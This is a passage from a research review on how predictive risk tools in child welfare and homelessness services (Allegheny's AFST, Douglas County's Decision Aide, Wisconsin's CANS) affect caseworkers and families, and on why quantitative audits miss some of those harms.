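The county's monitoring of overrides seems to have produced agreement without persuading anyone. Supervisors have to give written reasons for each override, and workers said the replies, when any came, mostly explained why the score was right. Some stopped sending feedback, which deprives the county of a good way to find the tool's mistakes. Monitoring overrides is still reasonable, since a high-risk protocol would have little effect if supervisors could ignore it without consequence.

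### Removal within two years, or danger now

Screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now, not how likely the child is to be removed within two years. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school, whose score is high because of the family's records with various programmes. The supervisor said truancy "doesn't put a 15 or 16-year-old kid at high risk".

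In the design interviews, Kawakami and colleagues asked five workers whether the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assessed, and all five thought it did. A screener quoted in the main study went further and said that the risk of removal was "inherently going to be increased by our involvement", because only the agency can remove a child. This is much the same objection as the one in the ACLU audit, but from someone who runs the tool.

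The developers intended this difference because they wanted the score to add a longer view to the screeners' focus on the present. In 2018, a deputy director of the department described getting screeners to trust the score as "a process". Some workers accepted the longer view in principle, but they had no explanation of how to combine a two-year forecast with a decision about today.

Workers also described benefits. All four supervisors and four of the screeners said the score helped when they were unsure or, in one case, in a hurry. One screener thought it could correct for personal bias when a report concerned something like a dirty house, where a screener can mistake disapproval for concern. Another felt that decisions had become more consistent. Workers found scores of roughly 10 to 14 the least helpful and generally disregarded them.

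### Forty-one recorded meetings in Colorado

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, also had little use for middling scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied verbatim transcripts of meetings at the county's Department of Human Services, where teams decide together which reports to investigate. The county was running a randomised trial of a new tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, and agreed to film the meetings. Of the 52 recordings, 41 could be transcribed, and they cover 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, with a range of one to 40 minutes.

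The Decision Aide comes from the Auckland centre whose researchers worked on the AFST. Like the AFST, it gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of placement within two years. It uses 460 pieces of data, but not the current allegation or parents' criminal records. Under the rules, teams had to discuss the report and reach an assessment before looking at the score.

Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their team's view, and the researchers never saw a team question one. They were indifferent to scores in the middle. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. The screen also showed the share of children at each score who were placed, which was under 5 per cent for scores below 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. No team used these percentages to set a threshold for investigating.

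Teams focused most on scores that surprised them, and they usually found reasons to dismiss those scores. One caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." Teams argued that the tool gave too much weight to history or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. In a neglect case with a score of 19, a caseworker defended screening out the report on the grounds that the child had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

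Some of these explanations must have been wrong. One caseworker attributed a low score to the family having only one drink-driving charge, but the Decision Aide doesn't use criminal records. So workers in both counties discounted scores partly because they misunderstood what data went into them, even though the Douglas County caseworkers had received three hours of training.

Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to screen out an ambiguous report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, they took another look at lacerations that might have come from scratching. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable and alerted the colleagues handling the open report.

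Two changes in 207 reports is few, but teams discussed some of those reports without access to the score, so there were fewer than 207 opportunities for a change. The researchers also found no association between higher scores and decisions to investigate. That result is weaker support than it seems, because the margin of error is wide enough to include a tripling of the odds of an investigation between a score of 1 and a score of 20.

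They also found no principled resistance to the tool, and nobody in the transcripts treated it as a threat to the profession. But in Allegheny, one screener told the interviewers "I hate it" and said the score should have no role at all. The Douglas County caseworkers may have minded less because their tool was new and left the decision to them. But the transcripts are poor evidence that nobody objected, since caseworkers in a filmed meeting with a stack of reports to get through are unlikely to debate whether the agency should have a tool.

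Results from other counties suggest that scores can have more influence than Douglas County's transcripts imply. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, where giving supervisors a score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a Colorado trial of a tool by the developers of the AFST, who also supported the research. Teams did not follow the scores mechanically, but their written notes suggest that access to the tool turned discussion towards family structure and recent changes at home. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. If a score works by changing what teams discuss, counting the decisions they openly reverse will miss most of its effect.

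### A needs assessment that sets foster parents' pay

Hotline studies end when the report goes to an investigator or is closed. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) studied what happens later through a two-year ethnography (a study from inside an organisation) at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that serves families after the state has confirmed abuse or neglect. One of them observed 80 meetings about children's cases and then interviewed 20 staff.

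The tool that caused the most trouble was Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), which is a 104-item questionnaire, not a predictive risk model like the AFST. Its designers meant it to help professionals share information about a child and plan care. Policymakers later repurposed the answers, which an algorithm now uses to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and calculate what the state pays the foster parents. Caseworkers fill in the questionnaire within 30 days of a child's arrival or move and then every six months, relying on what the foster parents tell them.

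This means that foster parents are paid more for a child who seems to be doing worse. One supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child would treat it as their "standard rate" and press caseworkers to score the next child high enough to match. Caseworkers often had their own reasons to go along, because good foster homes were scarce, the basic rate was low, and losing a home meant another move for the child. Foster parents who helped a child recover were paid less after the next assessment. Another supervisor said that some excellent foster parents were paid half as much as others who made no effort.

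Staff also changed scores to make up for what the questionnaire left out. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to quit work to provide full-time care. CANS records only the previous 30 days of behaviour, so staff raised the scores in advance. Saxena and Guha call this repair work, meaning the extra labour people do to keep a system going when a tool doesn't fit the job. Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to do it without attracting attention. A programme director objected to calling it gaming, saying that CANS was really a policy and staff had always had to "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people". *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a paper on language models, lists altered inputs and overrides among the ways caseworkers outside Wisconsin have dealt with faulty tools.

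The repairs made decisions less consistent, since two children with the same needs could get different care depending on who completed the form and which homes had room that week. If a child's scores indicated a residential centre and none had space, staff altered the scores and sent the child to a group home or foster home that might not be able to cope. Some children went to therapy they didn't need, because exaggerated scores triggered a referral. The records also became an unreliable account of children's mental health, which would be a problem for anyone who later trained a model on them.

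Caseworkers in Wisconsin could see every item and manipulated the results, but they had strong reasons to, because a child's home could depend on the total. Allegheny's screeners have much less to gain from a different score, apart from avoiding an override. The Wisconsin case is therefore weaker support than it first appears for Allegheny's decision not to show its staff how the score is calculated.

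Staff at the same agency mostly liked another tool, 7ei (short for "seven essential ingredients"). A team uses it to discuss and score seven aspects of a child's trauma and support, then follows the scores over time without predicting anything. Saxena and Guha credit it with better outcomes for some families, but their evidence is what staff told them. The agency had also invested in training, expert advice and regular meetings, which might have helped without the tool.

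### What counts as a process harm

Saxena and Guha distinguish the harm a decision does to a family from "process-oriented harms", which make the decision-making process less fair. The broader idea of process harm also includes how people are treated during the process.

Suppose a screener sends a report for investigation only because the month's override count is already high, and the investigator finds a child in real danger. The decision was good, and an audit of outcomes would count it as a success. But the screener has stopped using their own judgement, which is a process harm, and the same habit could lead to an investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong. Needless therapy for a foster child in Wisconsin, by contrast, is a harm from the decision, although a process harm (the distorted scoring) led to it.

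Some nuisances are not process harms. The AFST's designers required written reasons for overrides partly to make supervisors stop and think, and the time this takes may be justified. The requirement becomes a process harm when staff, to avoid writing the explanation, agree with a score they believe is wrong, which Kawakami and colleagues suspected sometimes happened.

### What each method can detect

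The four kinds of evidence have different blind spots.

| Method | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Opinions of the tool, pressure from managers, events from years of work | Influence that workers don't notice or would rather not admit |
| Observation with questions | Gaps between what people say and do, and their reasons at the time | Rare events, and habits people drop while someone is watching |
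| Meeting transcripts | What teams say about many cases, and how often they openly change their minds | Private doubts, and objections to having the tool at all |
| Ethnography | Workarounds, incentives, and effects that travel from one decision to another | How common the same problems are at other agencies |

Study method can't explain all the differences between the Allegheny and Douglas County findings, because the caseworkers' situations also differed. Allegheny's staff had a mandatory protocol, a team monitoring their overrides and, in most cases, years of experience with the tool. Staff in Douglas County had a new tool that didn't require them to do anything. Method probably does explain some of the difference in the pressure caseworkers reported. Kawakami and colleagues promised Allegheny's caseworkers anonymity and left even their code numbers off the most sensitive quotations. A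 caseworker speaking on camera in front of colleagues has no such protection, though one Douglas County team did worry aloud that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score".

It helps to combine interviews, observation and focus groups. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, interviewed 26 people in two county agencies and observed staff using a tool on seven occasions. They then took their first findings to focus groups of workers, leaders, developers and evaluators, who could correct them. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool as a source of information and accountability, but said it fitted poorly with what reports contained and what the law required.

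Even so, these studies tend to leave out less experienced workers, whom a tool influences most. Eight of the 13 workers in the Allegheny study had been in their posts for at least five years. Saxena and Guha chose experienced staff because most case managers at the agency left within two years. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined hotline records and found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Researchers who talk mainly to experienced workers are therefore likely to hear that the score is easy to ignore.

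## How can people without technical training examine a tool's design and outputs?

Allegheny's screeners had to guess what went into the risk score, and none of the New York parents knew they had a score. People in that position can say whether they trust a tool, but they can't easily say whether it predicts the right thing, because nobody has told them what the alternatives were. Several research teams have made materials that explain a tool's design choices in plain terms, so that people can criticise each choice separately.

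### One comic strip for each design choice

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a tool that ranks homeless people for scarce housing. They call it by a pseudonym, the Housing Allocation Algorithm, but cite technical reports on the Allegheny Housing Assessment, so it appears to come from the same county as the AFST. The homes that become available there can serve fewer than half of the people who need one.

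The county used to rank applicants with a questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that the answers were unreliable and that the questions made people relive bad experiences. The new tool instead uses a person's records from the county's data warehouse. It predicts three events over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, at least one mental health inpatient stay funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking. The score, from 1 to 10, determines which housing waiting lists the person joins. A high score can lead to housing, so people have most to fear from a score that is too low, unlike with the AFST, where a high score can lead to an investigation.

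The researchers drew a short comic for each of eight parts of the system: the problem, the task, the data, the model's definition, training, testing, and use, and the feedback the county collects. They took the details from the county's long technical reports and checked them with county staff. The pictures helped participants who had difficulty reading. The same gender-neutral character appears throughout, so people could discuss the character's situation without bringing up their own.

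The comic about the model's definition covers which events should stand in for harm. Its opening panels introduce the choice, and the next panel is blank, with an open question about what the participant would do. After the participant answers, the researcher shares a few anonymous answers from earlier participants, including people from other groups, and the participant can agree or argue with them. The researcher then uncovers the last panel, which shows what the county chose. A participant who had suggested asking whether someone is going hungry, or is afraid of a violent partner, would see that the county chose emergency room visits, inpatient stays and jail bookings, which measure neither.

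Twenty-one people took part: 12 who were or had been homeless, five from non-profit services, and four county outreach workers who ran the tool every day. Each met the researchers alone, for 108 minutes on average, and received $60. Unhoused participants therefore didn't have to criticise the tool in front of county workers, but could still respond to what those workers had told the researchers. The disadvantage is that later participants may have repeated criticisms they had just heard from the researchers.

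### What participants said about each part

Some participants objected to ranking people at all. They thought everyone had a right to housing and that the county should provide more of it. One unhoused participant wanted to know what more the county needed to hear before accepting "that I'm important enough to live somewhere". Others accepted that somebody had to set priorities but thought the tool set the wrong ones. A formerly unhoused man said it seemed to favour people who cause problems for others over those who are "suffering internally". A service provider said that because hospital stays and jail are expensive for public agencies, the tool may be measuring the agencies' costs more than harm to the person.

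Most criticism of the data was about who is missing from it. Free clinics and street medical teams don't keep the kind of records the tool uses, and young adults or newly homeless people may have few records of any kind. Others avoid services because of how staff have treated them. One man who went to hospital in severe pain left after staff searched him three times. A woman said staff had missed her cancer because they assumed she had come for opioids. Old records can also be misleading. The same woman had first needed housing as a young person leaving foster care, but now needed it because she was too ill to work.

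The three predicted events have the same weakness. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then moves to a tent and stops going. That person's health is probably getting worse, but the records show fewer visits. Workers also expected some people to visit emergency rooms just to get out of the cold.

Several participants gave examples of scores they thought were wrong. One worker had met a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored only 3. A service provider thought a 25-year-old woman newly on the street would get the lowest score, even though she would be in more danger than someone with years of experience there. Participants disagreed about whether the model should consider race, which it doesn't. One service provider argued that a tool can't be equitable if it ignores discrimination, but an African-American participant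 who was homeless said race was not "a big deal because everybody has their battles".

Workers could run an alternative assessment based on the old questionnaire, but managers discouraged it. One worker said the developers had told their supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". Unhoused participants had doubts about the alternative, and one said he had got in because he was "a really good test taker". Workers also reported that some people with a score of 10 had gone into programmes with too little support because those programmes had more vacancies, which an accurate score would not have prevented.

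In the sessions, participants who had never seen the technical reports found specific faults in the tool's design. This is good evidence against the view of one county worker, who had doubted that people could give feedback on the assessment itself rather than on their experience of the housing. But a comic that explains how a tool works doesn't show how well it works. It can help a worker describe someone the tool misses, such as the person in the tent, but finding out how many such people there are would require checking the records.

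The sessions also can't show how many people objected to each choice, because participants kept returning to earlier comics as they learned more and Kuo and colleagues therefore analysed all the answers together. The researchers showed the comic about the overall problem last so that participants would understand the tool before discussing alternatives. By then, participants had spent most of the session on the tool's details, which may have made improving it seem more natural than replacing it.

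Understanding a tool's design doesn't necessarily give people power over its results. After her session, the woman with cancer planned to send the county updated medical documents, but these may not have changed her score because the tool predicts from records of services a person has used.

### Cards that start from a failure

A comic about a design choice leaves people to work out what could go wrong. Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Failure Cards*, started from things that people said had already gone wrong with the same housing tool. The project began when representatives of the local homeless community approached two of the researchers about its failures. Two service providers joined as co-authors and collected 45 accounts from people they knew of how the tool had harmed someone. The team grouped these accounts and compared them with published lists of AI failures, arriving at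 seven types:

1. A good prediction does not lead to a good decision.
2. The model predicts a misleading proxy.
3. The people it scores differ from those whose records trained it.
4. Nobody can usefully predict the outcome.
5. The model works less well for some groups.
6. People have no practical way to contest the result.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the tool, which defeats its purpose.

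The researchers turned each type into an invented story, partly to protect the people in the original accounts. Four panels introduce a character, show how the tool fails, and connect the failure to the harm that follows. They are followed by a question about what could help someone in that position. On the card about misleading proxies, Charlie refuses mental health care because of violent treatment in an institution. Charlie therefore has no recent inpatient stay, and the tool gives a lower score.

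Twenty-two people saw the cards: 11 with experience of homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. Most attended small workshops with others from their own group, often in churches that already ran services for homeless people. One worker said there were "lots of Charlie[s]". An unhoused participant added that people also avoid the emergency room because of the bill. Another man had come from a different county, and the local data warehouse held no records about him. The card about unfamiliar populations helped him make sense of his own assessment.

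The cards were particularly good at drawing out what people already did about these failures. Workers asked about domestic violence gradually, because some people say no to a direct question and only later realise that what they described was abuse. A small group of workers and providers had written their own assessment questions, hoping to use them to challenge scores. Participants also suggested counting visits from street medical teams the same way as hospital visits. That would solve part of Charlie's problem, but one advocate pointed out that agreements to share health data are rare and hard to negotiate.

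This method is weaker as a test of whether the tool fails. Every card describes how the tool has failed, so participants' recognition of the problem is partly a response to the story. The 45 accounts came through the contacts of two people who were looking for failures, and they can't be used to estimate how often the tool gets things right. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the cards may leave out failures nobody has noticed yet. They conclude that the cards improved people's understanding based on what participants said in the sessions, without a comparison group or a test of what participants had learned.

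### Choosing between fairness rules

A technical team may want a more precise answer from participants, such as which kind of equality a model should satisfy. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* reports 12 interviews in which researchers asked participants for this kind of answer. Participants used an interactive display of synthetic cases, modelled on the AFST's data, that showed a prediction of high or low risk for each child. They thought aloud while comparing pairs of children and looking at results for whole groups.

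The interviewers asked about three rules. Under unawareness, the model does not use a characteristic such as race. Statistical parity requires it to flag the same share of each group as high risk. Equalized odds requires it to be equally accurate for each group, both among children who are truly at high risk and among those who are not:

P(flagged | high risk, group A) = P(flagged | high risk, group B)

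P(flagged | low risk, group A) = P(flagged | low risk, group B)

The two groups then have the same false positive rate and the same rate of missed high-risk children. The researchers explained this with diagrams comparing infants and adolescents. One of their examples has these figures:

| | Infants wrongly flagged | Infants missed | Adolescents wrongly flagged | Adolescents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
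| Breaks equalized odds | 50% | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Meets equalized odds | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |

The second row is fairer by this definition because equalized odds only requires errors to be equal, however large they are. But it isn't better for anyone, since it misses far more infants at high risk and wrongly flags more adolescents.

Eight of the 12 participants wanted equalized odds for all five characteristics in the study: the child's age and gender, the family's race, its use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender. Statistical parity got 26 yes answers out of 60 (12 people times five characteristics), and unawareness, which means the model ignores the characteristic, got 25. Only two people wanted the model to ignore a child's age, because many thought younger children, who may not be able to describe what is happening to them, were at greater risk. Participants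 split six to six on whether the model should ignore race.

The preference for equalized odds is less firm than it appears from those numbers. Some participants took the question to be whether equal accuracy is enough to make a model fair, others whether it is necessary, and others whether models should be forced to have it. Two of the four who said no objected to the compulsion and might have said yes to a different wording. Many supporters also wanted accuracy to be high as well as equal, and several didn't want to lower it for one group to match another. Participants therefore mostly agreed on an ideal, but agreed less on what to give up when a model can't reach it.

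The list of rules also left out calibration, so participants never had to choose between equal error rates and a score that means the same thing for every group. The diagrams also marked which children were truly at high risk, which nobody knows about real families. A county that adopted equalized odds, the preferred rule, would therefore have to check it against placement or another proxy for risk, and participants had not agreed to that.

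For individual cases, the interviewers showed participants 14 pairs of children without the model's predictions and asked whether one child should have priority. All 12 participants agreed on only one pair, giving priority to the child with the more serious allegation. A majority gave the same answer for 11 of the 14 pairs, which is a fair amount of agreement on such difficult questions, although the study emphasises the lack of unanimity. When the children differed only in age, six people put the younger child first and five treated them equally.

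Comparisons became harder as the children differed in more ways. One participant thought race favoured one child while public assistance and income favoured the other, and decided by "two to one". This gave each factor equal weight, which the participant might not have defended if asked directly. Others made up a story to fill in missing information. The display showed only some of the more than 100 attributes used in real screening, so participants were judging a simpler problem than the one hotline staff face.

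The participants were four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't recruit parents who had dealt with Allegheny's child welfare system. That may have spared some families distress, but it means none of the parents spoke as someone the AFST had scored.

Simulation can help show what would happen if an agency adopted a participant's rule, which none of these materials shows. *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services*, by Ahrweiler and Gilbert, describes a project with case studies in nine countries that used games and agent-based models to examine decisions about welfare. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals, here applicants and social workers, follow set rules and affect one another. Participants can change a rule about who qualifies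 and see who gains and who waits longer. But the modellers have to decide how applicants behave, and those assumptions may be as hard for a layperson to examine as the original tool.

### When the tool works with text

A risk score applies the same design to everyone, so a comic can explain most of it. But knowing how a language model works does little to help people judge whether it has interpreted a particular case note correctly. They have to compare its answers with the note, and they need to know casework well enough to notice errors.

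*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reports an attempt at this with a large Canadian child welfare agency, which was worried that it kept some families under supervision for too long. The agency's caseworkers write a service plan with each family, listing activities such as attending treatment or learning to control anger. They then record every call and visit, an average of 73 notes per family. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could find the notes that showed work on the plan.

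To keep confidential notes on local computers, the researchers used Llama 3.1, a model small enough to run there. They told it to summarize each note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on a given activity. One researcher read all 6,031 notes from a sample of 100 cases and labelled them by hand. Two practitioners from the agency, who were also co-authors, helped settle the unclear notes. They had already corrected the themes the researchers had found in the notes.

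The researchers measured agreement between the model and the human labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for cases lasting up to 145 days and 0.40 for those lasting 233 to 387 days. In this second group, the model marked 47 per cent of the irrelevant notes as relevant. For the longest cases, kappa was slightly higher, at 0.47.

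Reading the model's mistakes was more informative than reading the scores. If a plan mentioned support, the model tended to accept any note about support. Because the researchers had removed names for privacy, it might attribute one parent's actions to the other. It also missed a note about a mother's psychiatric admission because it didn't recognise the hospital's initials or the term "Form 1".

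Newer and larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not resolve the cases people disagreed about. One plan said the agency would connect separated parents with a mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them. The practitioners explained that managers might not count this as work on the plan because it wasn't the caseworker's job, but that caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. A researcher working alone could have labelled the note either way and never noticed the disagreement.

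The practitioners' knowledge also matters for interpreting a lack of progress. In the longest cases, fewer notes concerned the plan as time went on, often because something new had happened. For example, a parent under house arrest could not visit their child. If a manager read the model's output as a sign that the family wasn't cooperating, the tool would cause a process harm even if it had labelled every note correctly.

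No families took part in this research. Practitioners can tell whether the model's answer matches a note, but not always whether the note is right. A parent might know that the agency had cancelled an appointment recorded as "missed". To check for such errors, parents would need to see the notes as well as the model's answers, and sharing those is a much bigger step for an agency than showing parents a comic.

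Participants can also start before there are outputs to check. According to the Block Center for Technology and Society's *CommunityAI*, researchers from the failure cards project worked with a peer-led mental health organisation in New Jersey to develop PeerCoPilot, a chatbot that helps peer workers draw up action plans and check clients' eligibility for benefits.

All of this assumes that the agency knows which tools its staff use. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar organisations about AI in British public services, especially those for children with special educational needs. Interviewees said that some council staff were secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, against national guidance. One said that council traffic to it had increased by "significantly over a thousand users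 a month". The interviews can't show how much of that traffic involved case notes. But if a caseworker pastes a chatbot's summary into a child's file without saying so, neither the family nor the next caseworker will know to compare it with the original.

Official tools can be hard to examine too. Councils also use automated minute-taking and Microsoft's Copilot to organise meeting notes, and they usually depend on suppliers to change these tools. One interviewee said that councils give suppliers feedback but are "at the mercy of vendors" over whether and when the suppliers act on it. The Allegheny comics were possible because the county had published detailed reports on its housing tool. A council that buys a finished product may not have the information to make similar comics.

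## Why do quantitative audits miss some of these harms?

An auditor can examine thousands of decisions, which no parent or screener can do, but has to work from data that agencies collect to run their services. Those data leave out much of what families and caseworkers described. Better records would close some of the gaps, but others result from the question an audit sets out to answer.

### The agency produces the outcome

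Parents complained that risk models measure the child welfare system rather than the family. This is hard to test in an audit because audits usually compare the model's predictions with placements, which are themselves actions of the system.

Suppose a county has two groups of 1,000 families, A and B, and abuse occurs in 5 per cent of each. Group B relies more on public clinics and benefit offices, where staff must report suspected abuse. The agency therefore scrutinises group B more closely and removes children from more of its families.

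| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families with abuse | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Families with a placement | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |
| Average risk given by a calibrated model | 4% | 8% |

If a model is well calibrated to placement in both groups, its average prediction for each must match that group's records:

Average predicted risk in the group = share of the group with a placement

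To pass the audit, the model must therefore rate group B as twice as risky as group A, and a model that gave both groups the same average would fail. But the passing model underestimates abuse by one percentage point in group A and overestimates it by three points in group B.

The agency made 80 placements in group B, but only 50 families there were abusive, so at least 30 families lost a child although there was no abuse. Placement records show an auditor the number of placements but not the number of abusive families. The records could look the same in a county where abuse occurred in 4 per cent of group A and 8 per cent of group B, and every placement was justified. An audit of these records can't distinguish the two counties, so a pass is not evidence for or against the parents' complaint.

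Health care has had a similar problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research on models that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Black patients often cost less than White patients with similar needs, so a model could put a healthier White patient ahead of a sicker Black one. Researchers could show this because they had data on patients' needs as well as their costs. Child protection has few independent measures of that kind. The AFST developers tried using hospital injuries as one, with mixed results.

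Some researchers are more comfortable with the proxy. Grimon and Mills describe removal as an outcome that implies a high risk of maltreatment. That may be true of most children who enter care, but the problem in the example still arises if the agency removes children more readily from one group than from another.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Allegheny's screeners described reports that the model scored too low because it couldn't take account of what the caller had said. If a screener trusts such a score and closes the report, the county may never find out that the child was in danger.

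*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) shows how much information a county can have and still lack this. The Allegheny data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables for each report. But they included placement outcomes only for the reports that the county had screened in. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on such records estimates:

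P(placed | record, screened in)

The hotline needs an estimate for every report that arrives:

P(placed | record)

Closed reports can differ from screened-in ones if screeners close reports for reasons that the record doesn't contain. Statistical corrections require every kind of report to have some chance of being screened in. If screeners always close a certain kind, there are no outcomes for that kind to use in correcting the model.

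*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that an investigation can also change the outcome. If a caseworker's visit brings help and the child stays at home, an ordinary audit counts the high score as a false positive. If a needless visit starts a conflict with the agency that ends in removal, the audit counts the score as correct. The paper proposes a counterfactual evaluation, which estimates what would have happened under a different decision. This is the right comparison, but it depends on finding similar families whom the agency treated differently.

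A county could investigate a random sample of the reports it would normally close. This would give much better data, but it would put families through investigations for the sake of measurement. Randomising access to the score, as in the Northampton and Colorado trials, is less intrusive, but it measures what the score changes, not what happened in homes that nobody visited.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use screeners' past decisions to fill part of the gap. They train one model to predict what screeners decide and pick out the reports where its predictions are almost certain. They then check that this certainty comes from many screeners' decisions rather than one or two people's. The final model learns from the screeners' decisions on the reports that pass this check and from placement on all others. In hotline data, they found cases that screeners consistently treated as high risk but that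 models trained on placement did not.

This is good evidence that screeners consider something that placement doesn't capture, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. Screeners may agree with one another because they share a prejudice, and the paper acknowledges that the data can't rule this out. Someone has to judge whether the rule screeners seem to be following is fair, and parents who have been subject to it should be involved.

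### Harm outside the recorded decision

If a mother stops seeing a counsellor because she fears how the agency will use the record, the county's data show only fewer appointments. A model that counts behavioural health records as a sign of risk may give her a lower score. The auditor cannot distinguish her from a mother who stopped going because she got better. Stigma and fear during an investigation are also hard to find in data that record when the agency opened a case and how it ended.

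When a parent's fear does appear in the records, it may count against her. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) analysed 2,000 cases from Washington State, where caseworkers both wrote notes and completed a standard risk assessment. More than 30 states have adopted that assessment, and developers have reused it in newer algorithms. One item rates the parent's "cooperation with agency". Each step towards higher risk on this item multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk rating by about 1.5, one of the strongest associations in the analysis. The association is partly circular because the same caseworker rates both. But a parent who is afraid to sign a medical release could easily have a record that makes her look more dangerous.

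The forms also conflicted with the notes. The form recorded no risk in 31.5 per cent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 27 per cent of cases where they described economic hardship. It recorded at least moderate risk in 45 per cent of cases where the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves. Some of these mismatches have innocent explanations, since a form may record that abuse happened while the notes show that the child is now safe. An audit of the forms would miss that explanation, and neither document contains the family's own account.

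### Extra work for caseworkers

Some of Allegheny's screeners agreed with scores against their better judgement because managers were counting overrides. In the data, their decisions look the same as those of screeners who found the scores convincing. An auditor who finds a high rate of agreement could reasonably but wrongly conclude that staff trust the tool.

Caseworkers who correct for a tool's faults can also make it look better. If a screener spends an extra half-hour working out that a high score reflects a custody dispute, and the family avoids a needless investigation, an audit of outcomes counts that as a good result under the tool. The half-hour is part of the work of using the tool, but normally nobody records it. In Wisconsin, staff went further and altered the answers, so an audit of those answers would partly have measured their workarounds.

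Agencies could fix some of this cheaply by having workers write down a recommendation before they see the score and again after. Douglas County already required teams to reach an assessment first. If the teams also recorded it, an auditor could see how often they changed their assessment after seeing the score, though not whether they did so willingly.

### Averages and one family's loss

Suppose a tool prevents 40 needless investigations and causes 30 others. An audit would correctly report that the total had fallen by 10. The 30 families are still worse off, but they can't find out that the tool was the reason, because nobody knows which decisions would have been different without it. A county can reasonably use a tool's average effect to decide whether to keep it, but the average doesn't show whether the tool wronged a particular family.

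In March 2023, the Associated Press's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* described what happened to Andrew and Lauren Hackney after their seven-month-old daughter began refusing her bottles during a national formula shortage. She became severely dehydrated, and they took her to an emergency room on their doctor's advice. She recovered, but Allegheny County put her in foster care instead of letting her go home. Lauren has ADHD, which affects her memory, and Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. When a social worker asked how often he fed the baby, he took the question literally and said twice a day. He struggled to explain that her mother, grandmother and aunt fed her too.

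An agency's database probably has no field for that misunderstanding. It is also unclear whether the AFST contributed to the family's loss, and the county would not disclose any score. The couple's lawyer, Robin Frank, said in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that a caseworker had told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." That is hard to reconcile with the county's position that later caseworkers aren't allowed to know scores. A report about a severely dehydrated baby might also have led to an investigation whatever the score was. Settling the matter would require the score and the reasons for the original screening decision.

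### Taking the tool's purpose as given

Most audits measure how well a tool does its job without examining whether the agency should want that job done. Parents in the 2022 workshops objected to being monitored and suggested using the data to scrutinise agencies instead. An audit of the AFST can't evaluate that alternative because it covers only the AFST's predictions.

Researchers have mostly studied the tools agencies wanted. In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) examined 50 papers and reports on US child welfare. Twenty-eight concerned the risk of future maltreatment, 15 recommended a type of placement, and five looked at what makes a placement successful. Only two used agency characteristics as predictors, and one used caseworker characteristics. If a family's outcome depends on an overworked caseworker, a model with no caseworker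 data may attribute that outcome to the family.

How much harm an error does also depends on the model's purpose. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the AFST with Hello Baby, another predictive model in Allegheny County, which helps decide which families to offer early support. An AFST false positive can contribute to an unjust separation, whereas a family wrongly flagged by Hello Baby should only receive an offer it doesn't need. The paper concludes that Hello Baby can work with data of moderate quality. This is persuasive as long as families see the offer as help. Participants in the 2018 workshops did not see it that way when an offer came with the odds of removal.

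A tool can also change an agency's priorities. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that if screeners start investigating mainly the families likely to lose a child, they may overlook children who could be helped at home. The agency would also seem more hostile, because visits would more often end in separation. This change would score as an improvement in an audit that rewards accurate prediction of placement.

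### What an audit can find and participants usually can't

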